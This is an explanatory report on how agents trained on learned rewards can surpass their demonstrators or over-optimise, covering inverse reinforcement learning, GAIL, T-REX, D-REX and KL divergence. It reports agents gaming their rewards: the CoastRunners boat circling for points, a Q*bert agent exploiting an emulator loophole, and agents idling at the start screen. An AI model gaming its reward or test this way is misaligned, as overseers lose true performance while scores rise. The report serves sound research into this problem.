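# Over-optimisation of learned rewards by agents that surpass their demonstrators

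## Experts, learned rewards and how over-optimisation is measured

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward that captures what the designers want, so they estimate one, usually from recordings of an expert at work or from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. An agent that maximises this estimate need not copy the expert and can become more skilled. It can also learn behaviour that scores very well on the estimate but performs badly at the task.

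Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the estimated reward while real performance stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Agent, policy, reward and return

In the computer game CoastRunners, boats race around a course. The agent is the program that steers a boat, and the game is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, here the picture on the screen, and responds with an action, such as turning left. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in practice a neural network that gives each available action a probability. After each action the environment supplies a reward, and the sum of the rewards over a whole race is the return. Many algorithms shrink later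 rewards by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 on three successive steps give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that its researchers trained on this score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

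In a hypothetical example, a full lap takes a minute and hits ten targets worth one point each, while one turn of the lagoon takes fifteen seconds and hits three. A minute of racing then earns 10 points and a minute of circling earns 12, so circling is the better policy under that reward. The learning algorithm worked correctly, and the fault was in the reward. The true reward measures what the designers want, which here was a fast finish ahead of the other boats. A reward is misspecified when it differs from the true reward in ways that change which behaviour is best. Doubling the value of every target would be harmless because it wouldn't change how the policies rank.

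People wrote the CoastRunners reward by hand. OpenAI's post on the problem suggested two alternatives: let the agent imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or let people judge the quality of its attempts. Learning the reward avoids errors in writing it by hand but introduces another source of error. The post warned that if a neural network extrapolates the reward, the result could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

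### Learning a reward from demonstrations

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as one or more proficient agents, human or artificial, whose recorded behaviour the learner uses. In this report, the expert, or demonstrator, is whoever supplied the recordings, and may be far from the best possible player. The simplest way to use the recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe cloning and its relatives as ways to learn how an expert solves a task. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find out why the expert acts as it does, by looking for a reward function that would explain its choices. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a new policy on that function.

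According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Stuart Russell raised the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to build agents that do well in a particular domain. They also held that a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who provides routes through a city. A cloned policy reproduces the turns on those routes, while a reward that penalised travel time, for example, would also rank routes that the expert never drove.

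To get from choices to a reward, the method needs an assumption about how the expert chooses. In the version that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out, the expert takes action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

π₀(a|s) × exp( r(s,a) / β )

where r is the unknown reward, π₀ is a default policy and β sets how noisy the choices are. With a small β the expert almost always takes the best action. With a large one the expert mostly follows the default. The algorithm adjusts r until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them. Most methods do this by alternation: they work out the best policy for the current reward, compare it with the recordings, correct the reward and start again.

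*Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls inferring a reward from demonstrations an ill-posed problem, because several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but real demonstrations contain noise and mistakes, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out. The features available to the reward function may also leave out things the expert cared about.

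### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate. Few could steer a many-jointed robot with an inhuman body, for example, but most could tell which of two attempts looks better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for training agents from such judgements. As the agent acts in its environment, the software picks pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person marks the better clip or calls a tie. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the rewards that the model outputs. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, although the researchers had no written reward for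 the task.

The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) for clip B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) )

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73 per cent chance that the person picks A. If the person picks A, the penalty in training is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person picks B, the penalty is about 1.31, and training adjusts the network's rewards to give that choice a higher probability. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time. That lowers the 73 per cent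 to 71 and caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95 per cent, however wide the gap in reward.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, so a learned reward has no natural zero, and researchers usually shift and rescale it before training. A learned return of 40 is meaningful only in comparison with another policy's learned return under the same reward model.

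Here, "learned reward" means any reward function estimated from demonstrations or comparisons and used as a training signal. Some authors call it a synthetic reward because a model, rather than the environment, produces it.

### Learned rewards in current systems

Language models are the largest application. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, show how text generation fits the scheme. The situation is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the environment appends that token to the text. Only the reward is missing, and it has to come from data. Zeng and colleagues describe the standard pipeline, in which developers first train the model to imitate written demonstrations, then fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, and finally run reinforcement learning on that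 reward. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports that its V4 system uses a reward model that itself generates text for tasks whose answers are hard to check.

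Robots need learned rewards for a different reason. A signal that arrives only when a task succeeds gives a robot almost no information about the hundreds of movements before it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, survey models that use the robot's camera images, usually with a written instruction, to estimate how far the task has advanced. Several learn from successful demonstrations, assuming that later frames are closer to the goal. Others learn from rankings, or take a score from a general model of images and text with no further training. Zhang and colleagues regard such a raw score as a rough prior rather than a calibrated measure of progress. One weakness, indicated by the title of *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), is that the reward for the same movement can change when somebody rewords the instruction.

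### Hiding a known true reward

Developers in the applications above learned a reward because nobody has the true one. This makes over-optimisation hard for them to notice, because the learned reward rises both when the agent improves and when it exploits an error in that reward. People can judge the behaviour by watching it, as Christiano and colleagues did with the backflips, but this is slow, and plotting performance over a long training run would take a very large number of judgements.

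Researchers therefore use tasks that already have a trusted score, such as Atari games, and hide the score from both the agent and the reward model. The reward model learns from labels, the agent learns from the reward model, and the researchers plot the hidden score. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, blacked out the score on the screen. Christiano and colleagues removed episode endings that reveal information about the task. For example, if a simulation stops when the robot falls over, the agent can learn from this that falling is bad.

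A program can also use a known score to answer the comparisons in place of a person, always preferring the clip that earned more. Christiano and colleagues call this a "synthetic oracle", and Ibarz and colleagues write of "synthetic feedback". In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges, so the "true" performance there is another network's score. The word "synthetic" can mislead readers because its meaning varies. In these papers it describes labels that come from a known true reward; in the phrase "synthetic reward" it describes an estimate of an unknown one; and in Anthropic's summary it describes training text and images that AI models generated. Labels of the first kind are called simulated feedback here.

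Simulated judges are more consistent than people. On most of the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues tried, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only matched a simulated set 40 per cent smaller. They suggest that labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling may explain this. Human labels occasionally did better, and they clearly beat simulated ones on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked for an upright posture, which turned out to be a useful hint. An experiment with simulated feedback isolates the errors that arise in fitting and maximising a reward. It provides little evidence about the errors people make when labelling, so a good result probably somewhat overstates how well a method would work in real use.

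### Comparing the agent with the expert on both rewards

Researchers who have both the true and the learned reward can score the agent and the expert on each. The last column of the table uses the boat race again as an example. The true reward there is for finishing quickly, and the learned reward is a network's estimate of the true one.

| Agent's learned reward | Agent's true reward | Reading | In the boat race |
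|---|---|---|---|
| Above the expert's | Above the expert's | Real improvement | The agent finishes sooner than the expert |
| Above the expert's | Equal or below | Over-optimisation | The agent circles the lagoon, and the network rates this above a finished race |
| Below the expert's | Below the expert's | Failure to learn | The agent runs into the bank |

The second and third rows can look alike from the race results alone, but they need opposite fixes. An agent in the third row, which does badly on both rewards, may need more training or a better algorithm. An agent in the second row already does well on the learned reward it was trained to maximise, and more training would probably make its true performance worse. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in some Atari games, where the learned return rose as the game score collapsed. A fourth combination, lower on the learned reward and higher on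 the true one, is possible, but training does not favour it. It would mean that the reward model undervalues good play.

A comparison at the end of training can still miss over-optimisation. Suppose the expert's true score is 100, and the agent's reaches 150 halfway through training, then falls to 120 while its learned reward keeps rising. The agent finishes ahead of the expert on both measures and so belongs in the first row, even though over-optimisation lowered its true score by 30 points in the second half of training. Detecting this requires a record of both rewards over the whole run.

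### KL divergence

Experiments on over-optimisation often plot the two rewards against the distance that the policy has moved from where it began, or from some other trusted starting policy, called the reference policy. In many systems the reference is a policy that imitates the expert. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence. For a policy p and a reference q it is

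KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over the possible actions x. Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the boat comes to a fork, and the reference policy goes left half the time and right half the time. After training, the agent goes left 90 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats. An unchanged policy would score 0, and one that always went left would score ln 2, or about 0.69. The order of the policies matters, since swapping them in the formula gives 0.51. Divergences also add up over successive decisions, so ten separate forks with the same shift come to 3.7 nats.

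The rarer an action is under the reference policy, the further an agent moves from that policy by always choosing it. If the reference policy turns into the lagoon once in a thousand times, an agent that always turns in has a KL divergence from it of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, at that single decision. Always taking a brilliant short cut that the expert took once in a thousand races would move the agent just as far.

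## How a learned reward takes a policy past its demonstrator

An agent trained on an expert's recordings can imitate the expert, which keeps its performance near the expert's. It can instead learn a reward that captures why some behaviour is better than other behaviour, and then search for the behaviour that maximises that reward. This search can take the agent past the expert's level, but it also takes the agent into situations where nobody has checked the learned reward.

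### Matching the expert

In behavioural cloning, prediction errors compound. Suppose a policy cloned from recordings of an expert steers a boat slightly too close to the bank. The expert never went there, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back, and the next prediction will probably be worse. For this reason, cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, as Ho and Ermon (2016) observe in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

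Even a clone that avoids this problem is unlikely to beat its expert. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, expect it to do about as well as the average demonstration, or slightly better if the expert's mistakes are roughly random. Random mistakes vary, so the expert's most frequent action is often the right one, and a network that picks it avoids those mistakes. The clone repeats a habitual mistake because it appears in every demonstration. In their tests, a clone scored 83 at Enduro, a racing game, where the demonstrations averaged 86. At Seaquest, a submarine game, a clone scored 530 and the demonstrations averaged 524.

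Apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004, compares behaviour through features such as seconds per lap and collisions per lap. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. Ho and Ermon write the problem in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The algorithm looks for the policy π that minimises

max over c in C of ( E[cost of π under c] − E[cost of the expert under c] )

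where C is the set of possible cost functions. In other words, the policy must hold up under whichever cost function makes it look worst beside the expert. If the weights can be positive or negative, some cost function in C favours slow laps. A boat that laps in 50 seconds does badly under that one if the expert takes 60, and the safest policy is to match the expert's averages exactly. Syed and Schapire found a way round this. As Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, recount, they proved that a policy can outperform the demonstrator if the designers know which features are good and which are bad. Cost functions that favour slow laps then drop out of C. The method needs hand-made features, however, and somebody has to know the sign of each.

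Ho and Ermon proved that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning does not take a policy past its demonstrator, even though it produces a reward that an agent can maximise. Their proof uses the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. If the reward can be any function and nothing else constrains the choice, a policy trained on the inferred reward has exactly the same occupancy measure as the expert. The procedure looks for a reward under which the expert beats every other policy, so if the expert wastes ten seconds at every buoy, the reward has to favour that delay.

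### Adversarial imitation

Recordings cover only a small part of a large environment, so exact matching is impractical. Ho and Ermon's method, usually called GAIL after the initials of its title, approximates it with two networks. One is the policy. The other, the discriminator, estimates whether a given situation and action came from the expert or from the policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
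2. Update the discriminator so that it separates these records from the expert's more accurately.
3. Give the policy a reward for each step, which is higher when the discriminator attributes the step to the expert.
4. Improve the policy on these rewards by reinforcement learning, then return to step 1.

Given equal amounts of expert and policy data, a perfectly trained discriminator would output p / (p + q) as the probability that a step came from the expert, where p is how often the expert takes that step and q is how often the policy does. Suppose the expert cuts close to a buoy in 4 per cent of its steps and the policy in 1 per cent. The output is 0.8, and the high reward trains the policy to cut close more often. When the policy reaches 4 per cent, the output is 0.5. At 8 per cent it would be 0.33, so the reward would fall even if cutting close won races. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*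 (2018) makes the related point that GAIL's rewards can help a policy match the expert without corresponding to a true reward, which matters if somebody freezes a discriminator and reuses it.

In practice, a trained policy can end up above or below the expert's level. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Brown and colleagues trained a GAIL policy that earned 2,700, well above the best demonstration's 1,168. In the game Breakout, their GAIL policy scored 0.3, while the demonstrations averaged 34.5. GAIL is not designed to produce gains like the one on Hopper, so it would be unwise to count on them.

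*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses an adversarial loop to train language models to reason. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually depends on a verifier, a program that checks the answer. Many tasks have no verifier but have plenty of expert answers. A critic is given a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for picking correctly, the policy gets one when the critic picks wrongly, and both get a partial reward for a tie.

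Cai and colleagues also tried a critic that judged one answer at a time, but training became unstable. Such a critic can do little better than chance as the policy approaches the expert's level. Comparing pairs of answers and allowing ties helped. A single language model serves as both policy and critic, and the critic continues to train on stored old answers so that it can still detect earlier faults. Without that store, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent.

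The method did clearly better than cloning. On Countdown, a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, it scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 for cloning the expert answers and 57.7 for training with a verifier. On DeepMath, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 57.5 per cent, compared with 49.3 for the best alternative without a verifier and 66.2 with one. When GPT-5 judged poetry, a model of the same size beat the expert's poem 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for cloning.

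The model would still be behind the expert poets, and the reward would not help it overtake them. If its poems became better than theirs, the critic could learn to identify the expert's poem by its lower quality, and training would push the model back toward their level. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a correct answer is all anyone needs.

### T-REX: learning from ranked demonstrations

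Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), a method by Brown, Goo and colleagues, infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, so none of them has to be optimal under that reward. The method was used on Atari games.

The researchers took 12 complete games from an agent at successive points in its training and ranked them by score. From the 66 possible pairs of games, they drew 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long (longer for Enduro), and labelled the clip from the higher-scoring game as the better one. That clip never started earlier in its game than the other clip did, which encouraged rewards that rise as the game progresses. They trained the reward network on screen images with the score and remaining lives blacked out, using the Bradley-Terry penalty described earlier. A reward of zero everywhere would give each clip in a pair a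 50 per cent probability of being the better one, and a penalty of 0.69, so training moves away from it. They then used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a new policy on the finished reward for 50 million frames. This required no further labels, whereas Ibarz and colleagues' method used about 3,400 during training.

A ranking can carry information about behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Suppose three boats cover one, two and three laps in the same time. A reward for progress along the course explains their ranking, and it also scores five laps above three. Similarly, in Space Invaders, the screen that the reward network rated highest showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

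T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It scored 221 at Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 at Enduro, where the best scored 84. Cloning from the same recordings did worse than the average demonstration in every game. In 2019 this was strong evidence that a learned reward could take an agent past its demonstrator without human labels during training.

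Two features of the experiment make the method look better than it is. The demonstrators were weak, and the demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues used were on average 38 times better. Each published score also comes from whichever of three training runs had the best true score. A developer with only the learned reward could not choose a run this way.

### How the quality of the demonstrations matters

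Brown and colleagues varied the quality of the demonstrations on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. They grouped recordings from a learning agent into stages, with later stages including better recordings. The table gives the distance travelled, and its last column is for an agent trained with PPO on the true reward.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | Trained on true reward |
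|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, stage 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, stage 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, stage 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, stage 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, stage 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, stage 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The T-REX agent improved on its demonstrator by the largest ratio where the demonstrations were worst. For HalfCheetah, the ratio was 3.7 with demonstrations from stage 1 of the demonstrator's training and 1.6 with those from stage 3. The better demonstrations still produced a better final policy. The stage 1 demonstrations showed the robot crawling, and the reward learned from them led the agent to crawl faster, so it surpassed the demonstrator but kept some of its style. Only the stage 3 demonstrations led to a gait close to the best possible.

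Ant is the exception. Its learned reward tracked the true reward less closely, and T-REX performed about equally poorly with both sets of recordings. It beat the demonstrator that barely moved but fell far short of the one that travelled 54.6.

T-REX can tolerate some mistakes in the ranking, with wrong labels on up to about 15 per cent of pairs on Hopper. Assuming that the learning agent's later recordings were better, and ranking them by time, worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. With rankings by paid online workers, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight Atari games, but its score at Enduro fell from 587 to 0.03. The workers ranked only 59 per cent of Enduro pairs correctly, but label accuracy does not fully explain the drop. At Beam Rider they ranked just 63 per cent correctly, and the agent scored slightly higher than it had with perfect rankings.

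The researchers also trained T-REX on recordings of human novices, ranked by true score. T-REX scored 20,000 at Video Pinball, compared with the best novice's 4,210, and it also beat the best novice at Q*bert and Space Invaders. It did worse than the best novice at Ms Pacman and scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge, both maze games in which a player has to balance several goals.

### D-REX: making a ranking out of noise

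T-REX needs a ranked set of demonstrations that differ in quality. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) generates its own ranking from demonstrations that may all be equally good. Brown and colleagues first clone the demonstrator. They then run the clone with increasing noise, so that it takes a random action with probability ε and the cloned action otherwise. For Atari they used ε values of 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 20 games at each, and ranked the less noisy games above the noisier ones. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise that reward.

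The method assumes that the clone is clearly better than random play and that more noise makes it worse. Tests on nine tasks supported this, with scores falling fairly steadily as the noise level ε rose. The network learns to treat collisions as bad if they become more common as noise increases, but it can ignore the colour of the water if that stays the same at every noise level.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. On HalfCheetah it scored 973, compared with 188 for the single demonstration. On Hopper it averaged 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration, but its scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574.

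One reason to doubt the Atari scores is that the software squashed every learned reward into the range from 0 to 1. Because these rewards are never negative, an agent can gain just by staying alive. In an earlier version of the D-REX paper, *Ranking-Based Reward Extrapolation without Rankings* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), the researchers checked this by training an agent on a reward of 1 for every time step. The table compares its scores with those of T-REX and D-REX, which used different sets of demonstrations.

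| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
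| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The agent rewarded only for survival beat the best demonstration at Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, although its reward contained no information about the demonstrator. Beating a weak demonstrator in those games is therefore only modest evidence for the learned reward, although D-REX did score higher than the survival agent. Enduro and Seaquest provide much better evidence, because a player can survive indefinitely in them by doing nothing. The survival agent scored almost nothing in either game, and D-REX beat the demonstrator in both.

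During development, Brown and colleagues also found that the learned function often gave a small reward for merely staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it instead of playing. The researchers fixed this by adding recordings of complete inaction at the bottom of the ranking. They made this change after seeing the failure, and they acknowledge that it put some of their own knowledge of the games into the reward.

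### When a new trick counts as success

Both methods achieved their most impressive scores on Q*bert. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and one of the enemies is a snake called Coily. Brown and colleagues found that their T-REX agent had learned a repeatable way to score points by making Coily jump off the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed. Yet the learned reward predicted the true score poorly when play was better than the demonstrations.

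D-REX got its 22,544 points from what Brown and colleagues call a "known loophole in the game which allows nearly infinite points". In the earlier version of their paper, they say the loophole is in the emulator, the program that runs old Atari games on modern computers.

Both agents improved on their demonstrators in game score, the measure the researchers chose. But if the designers wanted skilful play, the game score is itself a misspecified reward, as it was in CoastRunners. A sensible test is whether the designers would want to keep the behaviour after watching it. Luring an enemy over the edge would probably pass, but exploiting an emulator fault probably would not, unless the designers were looking for faults.

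The learned reward probably explains the result at Breakout, because it tracked the true score well beyond the level of the demonstrations. There is good reason to doubt that it explains the result at Q*bert. The reward extrapolated badly there, and the survival agent reached 17,074 without any learned reward. T-REX also scored 66,082 with the online workers' rankings, twice its score with better rankings, although the workers ranked only 76 per cent of pairs correctly. The agent may simply have found that continuing to play Q*bert earns many points, and a success of that kind is no reason to trust the same method on another task.

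Pong shows how a faulty reward can go unnoticed. The reward T-REX learned was higher for long games in which neither side won or lost by much. The agent lost by 2 points on average, but Pong counts as one of the seven successes because the best demonstration lost by 6. If the demonstrator had usually won, the same reward would have made the agent worse than the demonstrator. D-REX had a winning demonstrator at Pong, and its agent lost by 9.5.

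In Hero, a maze game in which the player blows up walls and rescues people, T-REX scored 0, while cloning scored 2,167 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues suggest that T-REX failed because of poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. We can't tell from the score alone whether the agent maximised a bad reward or failed to learn from a usable one.

### A sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator

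Brown and colleagues proved a condition under which the agent is certain to beat the demonstrator's average. They write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network's inner layers. The true reward equals the learned reward plus an error that varies from state to state. The guarantee holds if

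J(best) − J(demonstrator) > F + 2e / (1 − γ)

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the gap in true return between the best possible policy and the demonstrations. On the right, e is the largest error in the reward at any state, and γ is the discount factor. F is the feature-count gap, which is the largest difference between the best policy and the agent in any one feature's discounted total over a run.

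The proof puts an upper limit on the agent's shortfall. Differences between the features the agent collects and those the best policy collects contribute at most F, and errors in the reward contribute the rest. An error of e at every step adds up to e × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which is e / (1 − γ). This doubles in the worst case, where the errors make the agent's behaviour look better than it is and the best policy's look worse, so the limit is F + 2e / (1 − γ). If the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds this limit, the agent must perform better than the demonstrator.

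If the discount factor is 0.99 and F is zero, 1 / (1 − 0.99) is 100, so an error of 0.01 per state requires the demonstrator's shortfall to be more than 2. An error of 0.1 requires a shortfall of more than 20. If the true reward is always between 0 and 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100, so with an error of 0.1 the demonstrator would have to fall short by more than a fifth of the largest possible return.

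The same formula also shows how accurate the reward must be. If the demonstrator falls short of optimal by 10, the reward can be wrong by up to 0.05 at each state, but if the shortfall is 1, the limit drops to 0.005. The guarantee therefore requires a more accurate reward when the demonstrator is better, and it can never hold when the demonstrator is perfect. The Ant results fit this pattern, as learned behaviour of about the same quality beat the poor demonstrator and lost to the better one.

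The condition is sufficient but not necessary. T-REX beat its demonstrator at Q*bert with a reward that extrapolated badly, and the theorem does not rule out such luck. The condition is also hard to check, because calculating the shortfall or the error requires the true reward, and e is the largest error over all states, including those that no demonstration reached. F depends on the trained agent's behaviour, but it drops out if the agent maximises the learned reward, because the best policy cannot then score higher than the agent on that reward.

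### Imperfect demonstrators since 2025

Recent work has tried to relax what T-REX and D-REX require of their demonstrations. *SPLASH!* (2025) extends the idea behind D-REX to long contests between teams. In a capture-the-flag task, its training data excluded the less noisy half of the noise range and the higher-scoring games, but the learned reward still ranked better play accurately. In the same task, the D-REX reward was too noisy to show clearly when a team gained or lost ground.

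*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers people who know how to do a task but cannot fully demonstrate it, for example because a clumsy controller limits their movements. It contrasts this case with T-REX and D-REX, which it describes as recovering near-optimal behaviour already in the data. That description seems too narrow, because T-REX nearly quadrupled the distance covered by the best stage 1 demonstration for HalfCheetah, which was 12.5 units out of a possible 199.

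Another option is to avoid a learned reward. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives its agent the environment's own reward and uses recordings of the expert as guidance. The agent relies on the expert less when it estimates that it can do better alone. Its returns were up to 130 per cent higher than those of a standard algorithm without an expert. With this method, the agent is not limited to the expert's performance and avoids the risk of a faulty reward estimate, but the task must already have a reliable reward.

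Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that the theory behind T-REX and D-REX guarantees improvement over the demonstrator but not recovery of the right reward. Rankings also cannot help when several demonstrators are equally good but know different things. Their alternative starts from an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. The algorithm rules out any reward under which a demonstrator's shortfall would exceed the limit, then picks from the rewards that remain.

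Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid world with 20 portals that act as short cuts, where each demonstrator knew one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly best route under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. None of the demonstrators was close to optimal, but together they covered all the portals. The method's weakness is that somebody has to supply the limits. When nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting them by trial.

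Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, estimate the demonstrators' skill from the recordings. They model each recorded action as coming from either an optimal policy or a poor one, with better demonstrators using the optimal policy more often. Suppose one demonstrator uses it 15 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent. An action that only the optimal policy takes will be three times as common in the first demonstrator's recordings, while an action that only the poor policy takes will be slightly rarer there, by a ratio of 0.85 to 0.95. A network that learns to guess who produced each action can therefore also learn which actions are probably optimal. Asking an expert a few questions settles which of the two groups of actions is the good one.

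The resulting score becomes the agent's reward, and the method keeps refining it on the agent's own behaviour. When every demonstrator was between 5 and 15 per cent optimal, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods on only the optimal actions. Unlike T-REX, the method works only if the good behaviour appears somewhere in the recordings. Pan and colleagues warn that maximising the score may not reproduce the optimal policy, since an agent may keep returning to a small set of high-scoring situations and actions.

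## Why a reward that fits its data errs outside them

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts demonstrations or comparisons held out from training. But an agent that surpasses its demonstrator does things that no demonstration contains, and this test gives little information about how accurately the model rewards them. A model can pass the test and still misjudge behaviour better than the demonstrator's because several rewards may fit the same data, the expert may not act as the algorithm assumes, or the model may rely on a feature that only happened to accompany success.

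### Many rewards fit the same expert

Suppose a task lasts one step and offers three actions, A, B and C, and an optimal expert always takes A. The demonstrations show only that neither B nor C earns more than A. Every reward in the table meets this condition.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best action | Best action if A is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | B or C |
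| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | A | B |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | A | C |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Any | B or C |

A reward of zero everywhere fits the expert's demonstrations but teaches the agent nothing. Training on any other reward that fits them reproduces the expert's behaviour, and the differences between these rewards matter only when circumstances change. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) calls a reward partially identifiable when the data leave this ambiguity. He expects that the ambiguity can't be eliminated, since people can do the same thing for different reasons.

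Ranking A first, B second and C last rules out every reward in the table except 1, 0.9 and 0. But the ranking does not fix the size of the gaps, so 1, 0.1 and 0 would fit equally well. The gaps matter when results are uncertain. An even gamble between A and C is worth 0.5 under both rewards, so an agent would prefer B to the gamble under the first reward and the gamble to B under the second.

An expert who sometimes picks worse actions reveals more. Suppose the expert takes A 70 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. Under the exponential formula for noisy experts given earlier, with an even default policy and β = 1, A must be worth ln(70/20) ≈ 1.25 more than B, and B ln(20/10) ≈ 0.69 more than C. Both gaps depend on the assumed noise and would double if β were 2.

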